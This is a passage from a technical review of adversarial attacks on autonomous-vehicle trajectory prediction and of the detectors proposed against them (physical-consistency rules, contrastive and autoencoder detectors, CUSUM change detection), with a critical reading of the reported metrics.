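Shifting the newest position by a distance d changes only one computed acceleration, because the car under attack has not yet seen the next frame. The change is d/Δt², compared with 2d/Δt² for a position mid-track. Until the next frame arrives, an attacker can therefore move the newest position twice as far for the same apparent acceleration. This exposes models such as FQA, which rely heavily on the last two positions.

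Attackers can shift a trajectory much further by moving several positions together. A car that accelerates sideways at 0.5 m/s² for two seconds ends up about a metre from its original line. Neither that acceleration nor its sudden onset breaks the nuScenes limits, which allow a single position to move sideways by only 4 centimetres on its own. The acceleration also adds little to the variance because it is constant once it begins.

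*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a printed pattern on a vehicle's bodywork. As the victim car approaches, its viewing angle changes and its camera software places the patterned vehicle farther and farther from its true position. The average false shift was 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. If the frames are half a second apart, as labelled nuScenes frames are, these shifts add at most about 0.5 m/s² to the vehicle's apparent acceleration. The added acceleration is small because the optimisation that designs the pattern penalises uneven steps between frames, and even steps look like a car moving sideways at constant speed. In simulated driving pipelines, the false motion caused hard braking in 55 to 62% of cases on average. Ju and colleagues suggested physical-consistency checks as a possible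 defence but did not test one.

Physically driven attacks can be smooth too. In the hidden lane change from the 2022 paper, the attack doubled the average deviation to the right from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, and the model recognised the lane change 2.5 seconds late. Zhang and colleagues tried to defend against the attack by training the model on randomly shifted trajectories and by replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Neither defence helped because, they explain, the adversarial path was smooth and natural for most of the manoeuvre.

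Averaging fails here because it barely changes the path. By the formula for acceleration, it moves each position by a(t) × Δt²/3, which is only about 4 centimetres for an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at two frames a second. The paper reports no result for the variance rule on this case, but the rule has little to detect in a path that smoothing barely alters. Averaging did work in another of the paper's cases, a false braking manoeuvre. The attacker's car drove about 10 metres ahead of the victim at a fluctuating speed, which is what the variance rule is designed to find.

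Later attacks have moved towards smooth trajectories. Yin and colleagues found that about 28% of the trajectories from SA-Attack had a maximum acceleration between 0.02 and 0.37 m/s². If no acceleration exceeds 0.37 m/s² in size, the variance of the acceleration cannot exceed 0.37², or 0.14. The variance for the driver braking for the red light was sixteen times that limit.

### What tracking noise does to acceleration

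A tracker's estimate of a neighbouring car's position is always slightly off, and the arithmetic so far leaves out this error. It changes the calculated acceleration in the same way as an attacker's shift would. At 10 frames a second, Δt² is 0.01, so an error of 5 centimetres in one position appears as an acceleration of 2 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 10 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake. At two frames a second, the same error would appear as only 0.4 m/s².

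Jerk is even worse. The supplement to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that positions accurate to about a centimetre and recorded 10 times a second produce a false jerk of around 20 m/s³ even when the real motion is smooth.

Real recordings can be much noisier than that. *PrognoseNet* (2020) estimated the position noise in Argoverse, another driving dataset, at 0.46 metres by fitting smooth curves to the recorded tracks and measuring how far the positions lay from them. Some of that distance may be real movement that the curves could not follow. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) explains that noise and real movement cannot be separated because driving datasets contain only noisy estimates of where vehicles were. A detector in a car also has only noisy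 estimates to work from.

Some errors are also not random. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) found that some Argoverse tracks oscillate and others suddenly jump to a neighbouring vehicle because the tracker confused the two. In recordings of a Nanjing expressway, *SevDiff* (2026) found 376 isolated spikes in speed among 1,041 vehicle tracks, with implied accelerations of up to 53 m/s². The spikes made up less than 0.05% of the observations, but a rule that flags a vehicle after a single impossible acceleration could flag up to about a third of the vehicles in this normal traffic.

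Engineers therefore filter positions before they compute accelerations. Both of these 2026 papers use a Savitzky–Golay filter, which slides a short window along the track, fits a low-degree polynomial to the positions inside it and replaces the middle position with the polynomial's value there. A seven-frame window and a cubic polynomial reduce the largest acceleration that a single 5-centimetre error can cause at 10 frames a second from 10 to about 1.7 m/s². If every position has an independent error of typically 5 centimetres, the computed acceleration still varies by about 2.7 m/s², as much as firm braking, so a detector would need a longer window.

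Filtering also removes part of the attack. The seven-frame filter reduces an attacker's lone shift by the same factor of six as a lone error, while a slow drift passes through almost unchanged because a cubic can follow it. A filtered rule is therefore worse at catching isolated shifts but better at catching gradual changes, because there is less noise. A longer window increases both effects. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) showed that as the window grows, the noise shrinks much faster than the real acceleration, but the acceleration eventually vanishes too. A longer window also adds delay, because a filter centred on the current frame has to wait for later ones. For a seven-frame window at this frame rate, the delay is 0.3 seconds.

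The right threshold also depends on how the data were recorded. *trajdata* (2023), a software library that gives many datasets a common format, shows that accelerations are tightly clustered in recordings from drones and fixed cameras. Accelerations in the Waymo and Lyft data, recorded from moving cars, include many more extreme values, some of them probably overestimates. A threshold tuned on drone recordings could therefore cause many false alarms in a car.

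### Newer physical checks

A detector can test a track against fixed limits on vehicle motion instead of measuring variance. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies five such limits, including one on the tyres' total grip and one on sideways jerk. The aim was to check computer-generated traffic, but the results for the generator's training trajectories are more useful here. Only about 84 to 96% of those trajectories passed all five limits, depending on the manoeuvre. For one manoeuvre, a cut-through, the pass rates for individual limits ranged from 88 to 99%, but only 84% of trajectories passed all five. Each added rule can catch more attacks but also adds false alarms.

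Fixed limits on motion work best against crude attackers. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* compares a new method with three older ones for generating aggressive driving that causes collisions in simulation. The researchers checked every time step against limits of 7 m/s² for acceleration, 12.65 m/s³ for jerk and 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration. Among collisions that a careful driver could have prevented, the aggressive car stayed within the limits throughout in just 3 of the 164 produced by the older methods, compared with 352 of the 362 produced by the new one. These methods were designed to cause crashes, not to mislead a forecast, but the result shows that dangerous driving need not be physically unusual.

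A physical model can also be part of a learned detector. *Towards Physics-informed Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Trajectories* (Sharma, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to recover data from added noise. The network was trained to reconstruct normal tracks, with a penalty for reconstructions that broke the equations of the bicycle model. It should have trouble reproducing motion that normal vehicles never make, so the detector flags a track if the reconstruction differs too much from the original.

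On GPS tracks from Beijing, this detector reached an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.94 without the bicycle model. F1 combines precision and TPR, and a perfect score is 1. The bicycle model evidently helped, but the task was much easier than detecting an attack on a prediction model. The tracks lasted 33 minutes on average, and the artificial anomalies included speed changes of up to 50% and sudden turns of more than 90 degrees. The scores are also hard to reconcile. If 5% of tracks were anomalous, as stated, the reported precision of 97% and TPR of 99% would imply an accuracy of 99.8%, but the reported accuracy is 98%.

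A similar check might work on the short tracks that a car records. *Physical spline for denoising object trajectory data* (Torzewski, 2025) describes a filter that makes position, speed and acceleration consistent and lets a vehicle move only in the direction it is facing. Filtering alone could hide evidence of an attack by turning an impossible track into a plausible one. A detector could instead score each track by how much the filter corrects it. This might expose tracks that no vehicle could have driven, but it would not help against an attacker who drives a real vehicle along the adversarial track.

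Other recent checks compare a reported motion with a separate measurement. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses false satellite signals that slowly shift a car's estimate of its own position. Each reported position may look plausible, so the method compares the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance implied by the car's own motion sensors. This can reveal a drift too smooth to break any limit on acceleration. But the method needs sensors inside the vehicle being checked, so a self-driving car cannot apply it directly to the vehicles around it.

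Vehicles that exchange radio messages can make a rougher comparison. In *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), the receiver estimates the sender's distance from the radio signal and drops a report if the claimed position differs from that estimate by more than a set tolerance. The researchers also tried lowering the sender's trust score after each failed check, but abandoned this because measurement noise made honest vehicles fail and lose trust.

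## Can a model of normal driving recognise an attacked trajectory?

A rule based on acceleration alone cannot distinguish a driver who brakes for a red light from an attacker whose track shows the same accelerations. A neural network that also receives the map and surrounding traffic might, because it can learn that drivers often brake at junctions but seldom on an empty straight road.

*Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents two early detectors of this kind, built specifically for adversarial trajectories. The *supervised* detector learns from labelled examples of normal and attacked driving, while the *unsupervised* one learns from normal driving alone.

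Both begin with the same feature extractor, a network that turns a traffic scene into 128 numbers. One part summarises each vehicle's recent track. Another, a graph neural network, passes information between neighbouring lanes and vehicles, so the numbers describing a car also reflect the road and traffic around it. Jiao and colleagues first trained the extractor as part of an ordinary trajectory prediction model and then froze it. Its features are a sensible place to look for an attack, since an attack works by changing features that matter to the forecast.

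### Learning from labelled attacks

In the supervised detector, a further network called an encoder compresses the 128 numbers to 32. Its training method, *contrastive learning*, moves the lists of numbers for normal scenes closer together and pushes those for attacked scenes away. Each training batch contains N normal scenes with lists s(1), …, s(N) and M attacked ones with lists a(1), …, a(M). For every pair of normal scenes i and j, the loss is:

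L(i, j) = −ln [ exp(s(i) · s(j) / τ) / ( exp(s(i) · s(j) / τ) + Σ exp(s(i) · a(m) / τ) ) ], summed over m = 1, …, M

The product s(i) · s(j) measures how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. Given normal scene i, the fraction in square brackets can be read as the probability of picking out the one other normal scene from a set that also contains M attacked scenes. Training adjusts the encoder to bring this probability close to 1, averaged over all pairs of normal scenes.

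Suppose there is one attacked scene and τ is 0.1. If scene i has a similarity of 0.9 to the other normal scene and 0.5 to the attacked one, the probability is 98% and the loss is 0.02. If both similarities are 0.9, the probability is 50% and the loss rises to 0.69.

The loss does not reward similarity between attacked scenes, so the encoder can push different attacks in different directions. This is useful if attacks have little in common except that they are not normal. An SVM then uses the 32 numbers to separate normal from attacked scenes.

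### Reconstructing a track from ten numbers

A defender may have no examples of the attack a car will face, so the unsupervised detector is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. The encoder reduces each scene to ten numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the track from them. Ten numbers are too few to store 20 arbitrary positions, so the network has to rely on regularities in normal driving. It should distort a track that lacks those regularities, and the detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

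Jiao and colleagues gave four of the ten numbers a fixed meaning. Three represent the driver's sideways intention: going straight, moving left or moving right. One represents *time headway*, the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point, as a measure of how aggressively someone drives. The remaining six are free. The correct intention and headway can be calculated from normal recordings, so nobody has to label them by hand. During training, the encoder pays a penalty for getting them wrong:

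Penalty = −Σ g(k) × ln z(k) + (h − y)²

Here g(k) is 1 for the correct intention and 0 for the other two, z(k) is the encoder's estimate for intention k, h is the correct headway, and y is the encoder's estimate of h. Another network checks that the ten numbers follow plausible distributions across many scenes, such as a skewed one for headways.

This design probably works better against jagged attacks than smooth ones. Ten numbers can encode little of an irregular zigzag, but a gradual drift to the left resembles the start of a lane change, which the autoencoder is built to represent. Jiao and colleagues did not report separate results for smooth and jagged attacks.

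### Results on Argoverse

The tests used Argoverse 1 and Argoverse 2, with histories of 20 positions over two seconds. Jiao and colleagues generated attacks with the optimisation method from the 2022 paper. Some attacks pushed the forecast sideways, while others maximised its average error in any direction. The conference version of their paper gives the displacement limit as one metre.

Altered trajectories counted as attacks only if they succeeded. A sideways attack had to cause a sideways forecast error of more than 1.5 metres, and an any-direction attack had to cause an ADE of more than 5 metres. Each cell in the table gives AUROC, then AUPR.

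| Detector | Argoverse 1, any direction | Argoverse 1, sideways | Argoverse 2, any direction | Argoverse 2, sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (supervised) | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Reconstruction (unsupervised) | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.79 / 0.48 |
| Plain SVM on accelerations (supervised) | 0.63 / 0.43 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.40 |

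The contrastive detector performed best, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. Reconstruction reached 0.77 to 0.83 without seeing any attacks in training, and beat the plain SVM, which was trained on labelled attacks but reached only 0.59 to 0.75.

The AUPR figures are harder to interpret because random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of attacked scenes in the test data, which the paper doesn't report. Two other unsupervised detectors that Jiao and colleagues tried did little better than chance, with AUPRs of 0.26 to 0.36, so about a quarter of the test scenes were probably attacked.

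We can also use that estimate to approximate false positive rates (FPRs). Jiao and colleagues report the F1 score at the threshold where each detector catches 80% of attacks (a TPR of 0.8). F1 is 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR), so the contrastive detector's F1 of 0.81 on any-direction attacks in Argoverse 1 implies a precision of 82%. In 1,000 scenes with 250 attacks, the detector would catch 200 attacks and raise about 44 false alarms among the 750 normal scenes, an FPR of about 6%. The same calculation gives an FPR of about 22% for reconstruction and 45% for the plain SVM. On Argoverse 2, reconstruction would flag about 41% of normal scenes.

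These figures don't support the assumption in *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* that anomaly detectors can easily identify the earlier attacks. A detector trained on examples of such attacks did well, but one trained only on normal driving did not.

The AUROC also sets a minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between normal and attacked inputs, whatever the share of attacks. Since TPR cannot exceed FPR + TV, the AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2. An AUROC of 0.98 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.80, so the sideways attacks in this test were, as a group, very different from the normal scenes. The minimum from the 2022 variance rule on ApolloScape was 0.61.

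### An unfamiliar attack

A supervised detector may learn the features of one type of attack and miss others. Jiao and colleagues checked this by training on sideways attacks in Argoverse 1 and testing on attacks in any direction. The contrastive detector's AUROC fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, but its AUPR fell from 0.86 to 0.75. If a quarter of the scenes were attacked, its FPR at a TPR of 80% rose from about 6% to about 16%, so a car using it would raise nearly three times as many false alarms to catch the same share of attacks. Sideways attacks remained fairly easy to detect after training on any-direction attacks.

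In the same experiment, Jiao and colleagues tested whether the fixed meanings in the autoencoder helped, by training SVMs on its ten numbers with and without the penalty for wrong intentions and headways. When the training and test attacks were of the same kind, the penalty made no real difference, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. When the test attacks were unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.81 with the penalty and only 0.58 without it. This suggests that numbers describing driving transfer better to a new attack than numbers that only separated the old one from normal driving.

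However, the same optimiser produced both kinds of attack under the same displacement limit, and only its objective changed. The result is therefore little evidence about attacks built in a different way, such as SA-Attack with its smooth, simulated steering. The attackers in these tests also didn't try to avoid the detector.

### Strong attacks and difficult scenes

Counting only successful attacks is defensible, since a shift that leaves the forecast intact needs no alarm. But the thresholds exclude some attacks that could do harm. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2022 paper's false lane change, with a deviation of 1.27 metres, would make the self-driving car brake hard. That attack would not have counted if the 1.5-metre threshold refers to the average deviation. Stronger attacks may also be easier to detect, and if so, the scores are too favourable.

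Including only successful attacks may favour certain kinds of scene. If forecasts are easier to disrupt at junctions than on straight roads, for example, the attacked group will contain more junctions than the normal group. A detector that receives the map could then score well partly by recognising junctions, and some of the distance of 0.80 would come from the roads instead of the attack. Researchers could rule this out by comparing each attacked scene with its unaltered version, but Jiao and colleagues report no such comparison.

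This effect can be large. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors on a related task, predicting when an end-to-end driving model will plan a bad path. One type of failure was a planned heading more than 10 degrees from an expert driver's. The driving command alone predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795, because they are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Among strongly curved paths, where most of them occurred, every monitor performed close to chance.

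The comparison with the plain SVM is also less impressive than it looks, because Jiao and colleagues compared their detectors only with the SVM, which the simple variance rule had beaten in the 2022 tests. The noisy positions in Argoverse also put any method based on acceleration at a disadvantage, so a simple rule might come closer to the learned detectors on cleaner tracks.

For sideways attacks on Argoverse 2, the paper gives the contrastive detector an F1 of 0.99 at a TPR of 80%, which is impossible. With perfect precision, F1 at that TPR is at most 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.89. The conference version repeats the figure, which may be a misprint or come from a different threshold. The AUROC and AUPR don't depend on this threshold, so the error doesn't by itself invalidate them.

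### Detectors of unusual driving

Schumann and colleagues cite another unsupervised detector of attacks on trajectory prediction, from 2024. But most newer work on learned detectors is about detecting unusual driving or unfamiliar conditions. *A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* (2022) gives the usual motivation, which is that human drivers notice abnormal situations and slow down at once, and a self-driving car needs a similar ability.

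In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026) looked for dangerous scenes in NGSIM's freeway recordings. They trained a transformer to forecast the motion of a car and up to six neighbours. For every vehicle and frame, they added the position error in metres to half the speed error in metres per second, and they used the largest result as the scene's score. They then picked out the anomalies with an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest.

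The transformer method flagged 2,832 scenes, 2,444 of which were also flagged by at least one of two simpler methods. One looked for cars less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, and the other applied an isolation forest to four physical measurements. In one of the 388 scenes that only the transformer method flagged, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly.

Lyu and colleagues did not test any attacks. Their recordings had no labels for dangerous scenes, so they could not calculate a true or false positive rate. They set the expected share of anomalies at 15% themselves. The score compares a forecast with the 2.5 seconds of driving that followed it, so the method is better suited to searching recordings than to warning a car. Detectors that use forecast errors while driving have to deal with this delay.

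*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025) uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a driver's goals from their behaviour. This produces a reward function, which scores each moment of driving. The researchers added different amounts of noise to a competent simulated driver and ranked the resulting trips from worst to best. They then trained the reward function to give better trips a higher total score.

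Bastola and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the observations, actions and rewards whether a trip would end in a crash or off the road. They cut the training trips short at random points so that the classifier had to recognise trouble early. They gave it no labels for particular kinds of bad driving.

The detector was tested on more than 14,000 simulated trips, with fixed rules used to label sudden braking, sharp turns, zigzags, tailgating and frequent lane changes as anomalies. It had a reported AUROC of 0.90, precision of 75.4%, TPR of 90.2% and accuracy of 82.8%. The last three figures imply that about 44% of the trips were anomalous and that the detector flagged about 23% of the normal ones.

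The tests included simulated rain, fog and failing lidar beams, but no crafted attacks. F1 even rose from 0.82 to 0.88 when many lidar beams failed. Testing on random noise of this kind is no substitute for testing on attacks, because an attacker chooses the changes that do the most damage. The detector also uses the lidar readings and control actions of the vehicle it is judging, which a self-driving car has for itself but not for the cars around it.

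The most direct evidence against relying on reconstruction error comes from *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), a paper on detecting conditions that were missing from a prediction model's training data. On the Shifts dataset, whose test data include new cities and weather, an autoencoder's reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. Jiao and colleagues' autoencoder did much better on attacks, but the results need not conflict, because an attack changes the motion itself, whereas cars in a new city may move much as they do in a familiar one.

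De Vita and colleagues' own detector splits each observed track in half and forecasts the second half from the first. The car has already observed both halves, so it can check the forecast immediately. The size of the forecast error was again almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.51. The detector instead uses the length of the error's gradient, which measures how sharply the error would change if the numbers entering the network's last layer changed slightly. This gave an AUROC of 0.71. In a separate simulator test, computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough to use in a car.

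De Vita and colleagues also removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the Argoverse training data and tested whether the detector could detect the missing manoeuvres. The AUROC was 0.70 to 0.79. But the unfamiliar manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. They attribute this to unstable training. Such a reversal would be a serious problem in a car, because an engineer has to decide in advance whether a high or a low score should trigger the alarm. These experiments did not include attacks either.

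### Why unusual driving is a poor stand-in for an attack

Bad driving usually stands out because the driver isn't trying to hide it, whereas an attacker tries to look ordinary. We therefore can't infer how well a detector catches attacks from its score on bad driving. A detector that catches 90% of tailgating and zigzagging could catch most adversarial trajectories or miss nearly all of them.

The scoring differs too. When a driver swerves around a pothole, an alarm counts as a success for a detector of unusual driving but as a false positive for an attack detector. A model could therefore improve on one task while getting worse on the other.

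An unfamiliar input does not necessarily lead to a bad decision, either. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* found that the novelty of the driving model's visual input barely predicted whether its plan would fail. A monitor trained on examples of failure did much better. In Jiao and colleagues' results, too, the detector trained on examples of what it was meant to find had a large advantage.

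A method's name is a poor guide to what it was tested on. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that monitors forecast errors to detect unfamiliar driving, but the unfamiliar examples in its tests are physically constrained attacks. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) simulates attacks, but very crude ones. In one, a car perceives the gap to another vehicle as ten times its real size, and the car's speed begins to oscillate. That oscillation is much easier to detect than a half-metre shift chosen by an optimiser.

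A better test would report the alarm rate separately for ordinary driving, unusual but genuine driving, and attacks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) ran a similar test for forecasts of traffic speed from roadside sensors. An attacker who falsifies low speeds can imitate a traffic jam, so the study checked the detector on the slowest quarter of the genuine data. The detector flagged none of these inputs, compared with 62 to 100% of the attacks.

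That detector had the advantage of comparing each sensor's reading with an estimate based on neighbouring sensors. A real traffic jam slows traffic consistently at several sensors, while a false reading does not match the readings nearby. In a driven attack on trajectory prediction, a car really drives the path, so there is no false reading to detect.

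## Can prediction errors over time reveal an attack?

In a driven attack, the sensors measure real motion and only the forecast is wrong. The error becomes visible when the other car does not go where the model predicted. A self-driving car can therefore store its forecasts, compare them with what happened and look for unusually large errors. Such a detector doesn't have to judge whether a movement looks odd, so it could in principle catch a smooth attack that passes every physical check.

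One large error is weak evidence of an attack, since prediction models are often wrong in ordinary traffic. Error-based detectors therefore add up the evidence from many forecasts. Statisticians study this kind of problem as *quickest change detection*, in which the distribution of a stream of measurements changes at an unknown moment and the detector should raise an alarm soon after the change but rarely before it.

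### Adding up the evidence

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. Let ε_t be the forecast error at step t, f(ε) the probability density of errors in normal driving, and g(ε) their density under attack. If g(ε_t) / f(ε_t) is above 1, the error is more typical of an attack. CUSUM starts at W_0 = 0 and adds the logarithm of this ratio at every step, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

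W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln(g(ε_t) / f(ε_t)))

It raises an alarm when W_t reaches a threshold b.

Suppose normal errors follow a bell curve with an average of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an attack raises the average to 4 metres. The logarithm then simplifies to 2ε − 6, so errors above 3 metres raise the sum and smaller ones lower it. In this invented run, the threshold is 6.9 and the attack begins at step 5.

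| Step | Error (m) | 2ε − 6 | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 5 (attack begins) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 7.4 (alarm) |

The large error at step 3 causes no alarm because a small one follows it. The ordinary error at step 7 slows the sum's growth but doesn't erase the earlier evidence.

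Without the floor at zero, the sum in this example would fall by an average of 2 per step in normal traffic. After an hour at two steps a second, it would be near −14,400, and an attack would have to last about another hour to bring it back up.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For CUSUM, the false alarm rate is one divided by the average number of steps until a false alarm. If successive errors are independent, a threshold of b = |ln α| keeps this rate at or below α. The threshold of 6.9 is ln 1,000, so it allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average.

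Once an attack begins, each step raises the sum by the average of ln(g / f) over attacked errors. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D_KL, a measure of how much the attacked errors differ from normal ones. Dividing the threshold by it gives the detection delay:

average delay ≈ |ln α| / D_KL

In the example D_KL is 2, so the formula gives about 3.5 steps, and the run took 4. If the errors are independent and the engineer knows both f and g, no other detector has a shorter worst-case average delay at the same false alarm rate.

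### Attacks presented as unfamiliar scenes

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) applies CUSUM to the errors of trajectory prediction models. Its stated aim is to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes, such as a complex junction that the training data hardly covered, in time to hand control back to a human driver. But Guo and colleagues created their OOD scenes with the constrained 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues, and two later papers by Guo and Su use the same kind of attack data. The results are therefore evidence about detecting attacks, and provide little evidence about detecting natural changes such as snow or an unfamiliar city.

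A detector that uses only the size of the errors cannot tell these causes apart. This may be acceptable for a safety alarm, since a bad forecast is dangerous whatever its cause.

Guo and colleagues tested GRIP++ and FQA on ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes, using 2,500 scenes from each dataset. The attack raised the average displacement error (ADE) by 35 to 165%, depending on the model and dataset. Both normal and attacked errors roughly followed a mixture of two bell curves, and these mixtures were used as f and g. For GRIP++ on ApolloScape, CUSUM detected the attack in an average of 3 steps with both mixtures and 8 steps with a single bell curve in place of each mixture. A test that compared each error with a moving average took 15 steps at the same average time to a false alarm.

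A defender rarely knows g, because it depends on the attack. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried a version of the detector that assumes an attack adds a fixed amount κ to the normal errors. When the true shift was 2.5, the detector worked with κ = 1 but failed with κ = 5 or 10. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a true shift η changes the sum by an average of κ(η − κ/2) / σ² per step. With η = 2.5, this is positive for κ = 1, zero for κ = 5 and negative for κ = 10. A small κ is the safer choice because it detects more attacks, although it detects large shifts more slowly.

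The simulated attacks also kept errors large for longer than a real attack easily could. In a sample run, the attack begins at step 490, more than four minutes into the series at two steps a second. ApolloScape's recordings last about a minute, so the series probably joins errors from separate scenes. Each error under attack was produced by an attack designed to spoil a single forecast, and sustained attacks are weaker. On ApolloScape, Zhang and colleagues found that single-forecast attacks raised ADE by 239%, compared with 142% for three-second attacks. Smaller errors reduce D_KL and slow detection.

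### Separate sums for easy and hard traffic

Forecast errors are usually larger at a busy junction than on an open road, so a single description of normal errors fits neither well. In *Dynamic Aware*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors switch between low-error and high-error modes. The high-error mode accounted for 5.9% of GRIP++'s errors on NGSIM's highways but 42.3% of FQA's on ApolloScape's city streets. Neither the number of nearby vehicles nor their speeds reliably showed when the mode changed, so the *mode-aware CUSUM* infers the mode from the errors.

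At each step, the detector chooses the mode that best explains the current error, taking into account how common each mode is. It then updates only that mode's sum and threshold. It adds ln(g(ε) / f_m(ε)) − d/2 to the sum, where f_m describes normal errors in mode m and d is proportional to the standard deviation of recent errors in that mode. Subtracting d/2 makes the detector slower to react when recent errors are erratic.

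The threshold is meant to have the same effect, but the published formula makes it proportional to 1/d². More erratic errors therefore lower the threshold, so the two adjustments work against each other.

Inferring the mode from the error can also hide an attack. Suppose normal errors are around 1 metre in easy traffic and 4 metres in hard traffic. If an attack in easy traffic raises the error to 4 metres, the detector will assign it to the high-error mode, in which 4 metres is normal. A detector with a separate measure of traffic difficulty could recognise the error as unusual.

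The mode-aware version still beat ordinary CUSUM in the tests. In simulations where the mode tended to persist but sometimes switched, it reduced the average detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and made false alarms rarer. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps. Computing time is not an obstacle, since the full method took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 4.3 for ordinary CUSUM and 29 to 39 for methods that run the prediction model repeatedly to estimate its uncertainty.

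### A high AUROC with a low AUPR

The mode-aware detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 for GRIP++ and 0.95 for FQA, but its AUPR was only 0.111 and 0.195.

| Detector | GRIP++: AUROC / AUPR | FQA: AUROC / AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mode-aware CUSUM | 0.93 / 0.111 | 0.95 / 0.195 |
| Ordinary CUSUM | 0.87 / 0.053 | 0.89 / 0.076 |
| Likelihood of a single error | 0.48 / 0.008 | 0.53 / 0.018 |

The gap arises because few steps in the test were attacked. The share was probably about 1 or 2%, judging from the AUPR of the detector in the bottom row, which was close to random guessing.

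For example, a detector might score 10,000 steps, of which 100 are attacked. If the scores of normal and attacked steps follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.93 allows a true positive rate (TPR) of 79% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. The detector would flag 79 attacked steps and 990 normal ones, for a precision of 7%. These false alarms hardly affect the AUROC because they are a tenth of all normal steps, but they greatly lower the AUPR because it depends on precision, which compares them with the 79 correct alarms.

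The rarity of attacked steps doesn't fully explain the gap between AUROC and AUPR. If the scores for normal and attacked steps each followed a bell curve and 1% of steps were attacked, an AUROC of 0.93 would give an AUPR of about 0.3, nearly three times the reported value. Many of the highest scores must therefore belong to normal steps, and raising the threshold would remove fewer false alarms than the AUROC suggests. Scoring each step separately may account for part of the low AUPR. A CUSUM starts low when an attack begins, so the first few attacked steps count as misses even if the alarm follows soon after.

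At two steps a second, the average delay was 8.2 steps (4.1 seconds) when the detector was given the distribution of attacked errors, 9.1 steps (4.6 seconds) when it was given only their mean and variance, and 12.4 steps (6.2 seconds) when it was given no information about them.

It is less clear how often the detector would raise false alarms at these delays, because Guo and Su report figures that differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. They give a false alarm rate of 0.034 to 0.036, which by their definition means a false alarm every 28 or 29 steps, or about every 15 seconds. Elsewhere, for similar delays of 11.2 to 12.9 steps, they report an average of 2,200 to 3,000 steps until a false alarm, or about 19 to 25 minutes. Perhaps the rate of 0.034 to 0.036 is actually the share of normal steps that the detector flags.

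### A harder retest

Guo and Su (2026) retested the mode-aware detector as a baseline for a newer one in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, and it did less well. Its AUROC was 0.88 on NGSIM, 0.82 on nuScenes and 0.77 on ApolloScape. To catch 95% of attacked inputs, it had to flag 36 to 51% of normal inputs.

Weaker attacks may explain part of the drop. In the 2025 tests, the attack raised GRIP++'s ADE on ApolloScape from 1.97 to 7.14 metres, the same figures as in the 2022 attack paper. In the 2026 tests, the ADE rose only from 1.48 to 3.74 metres.

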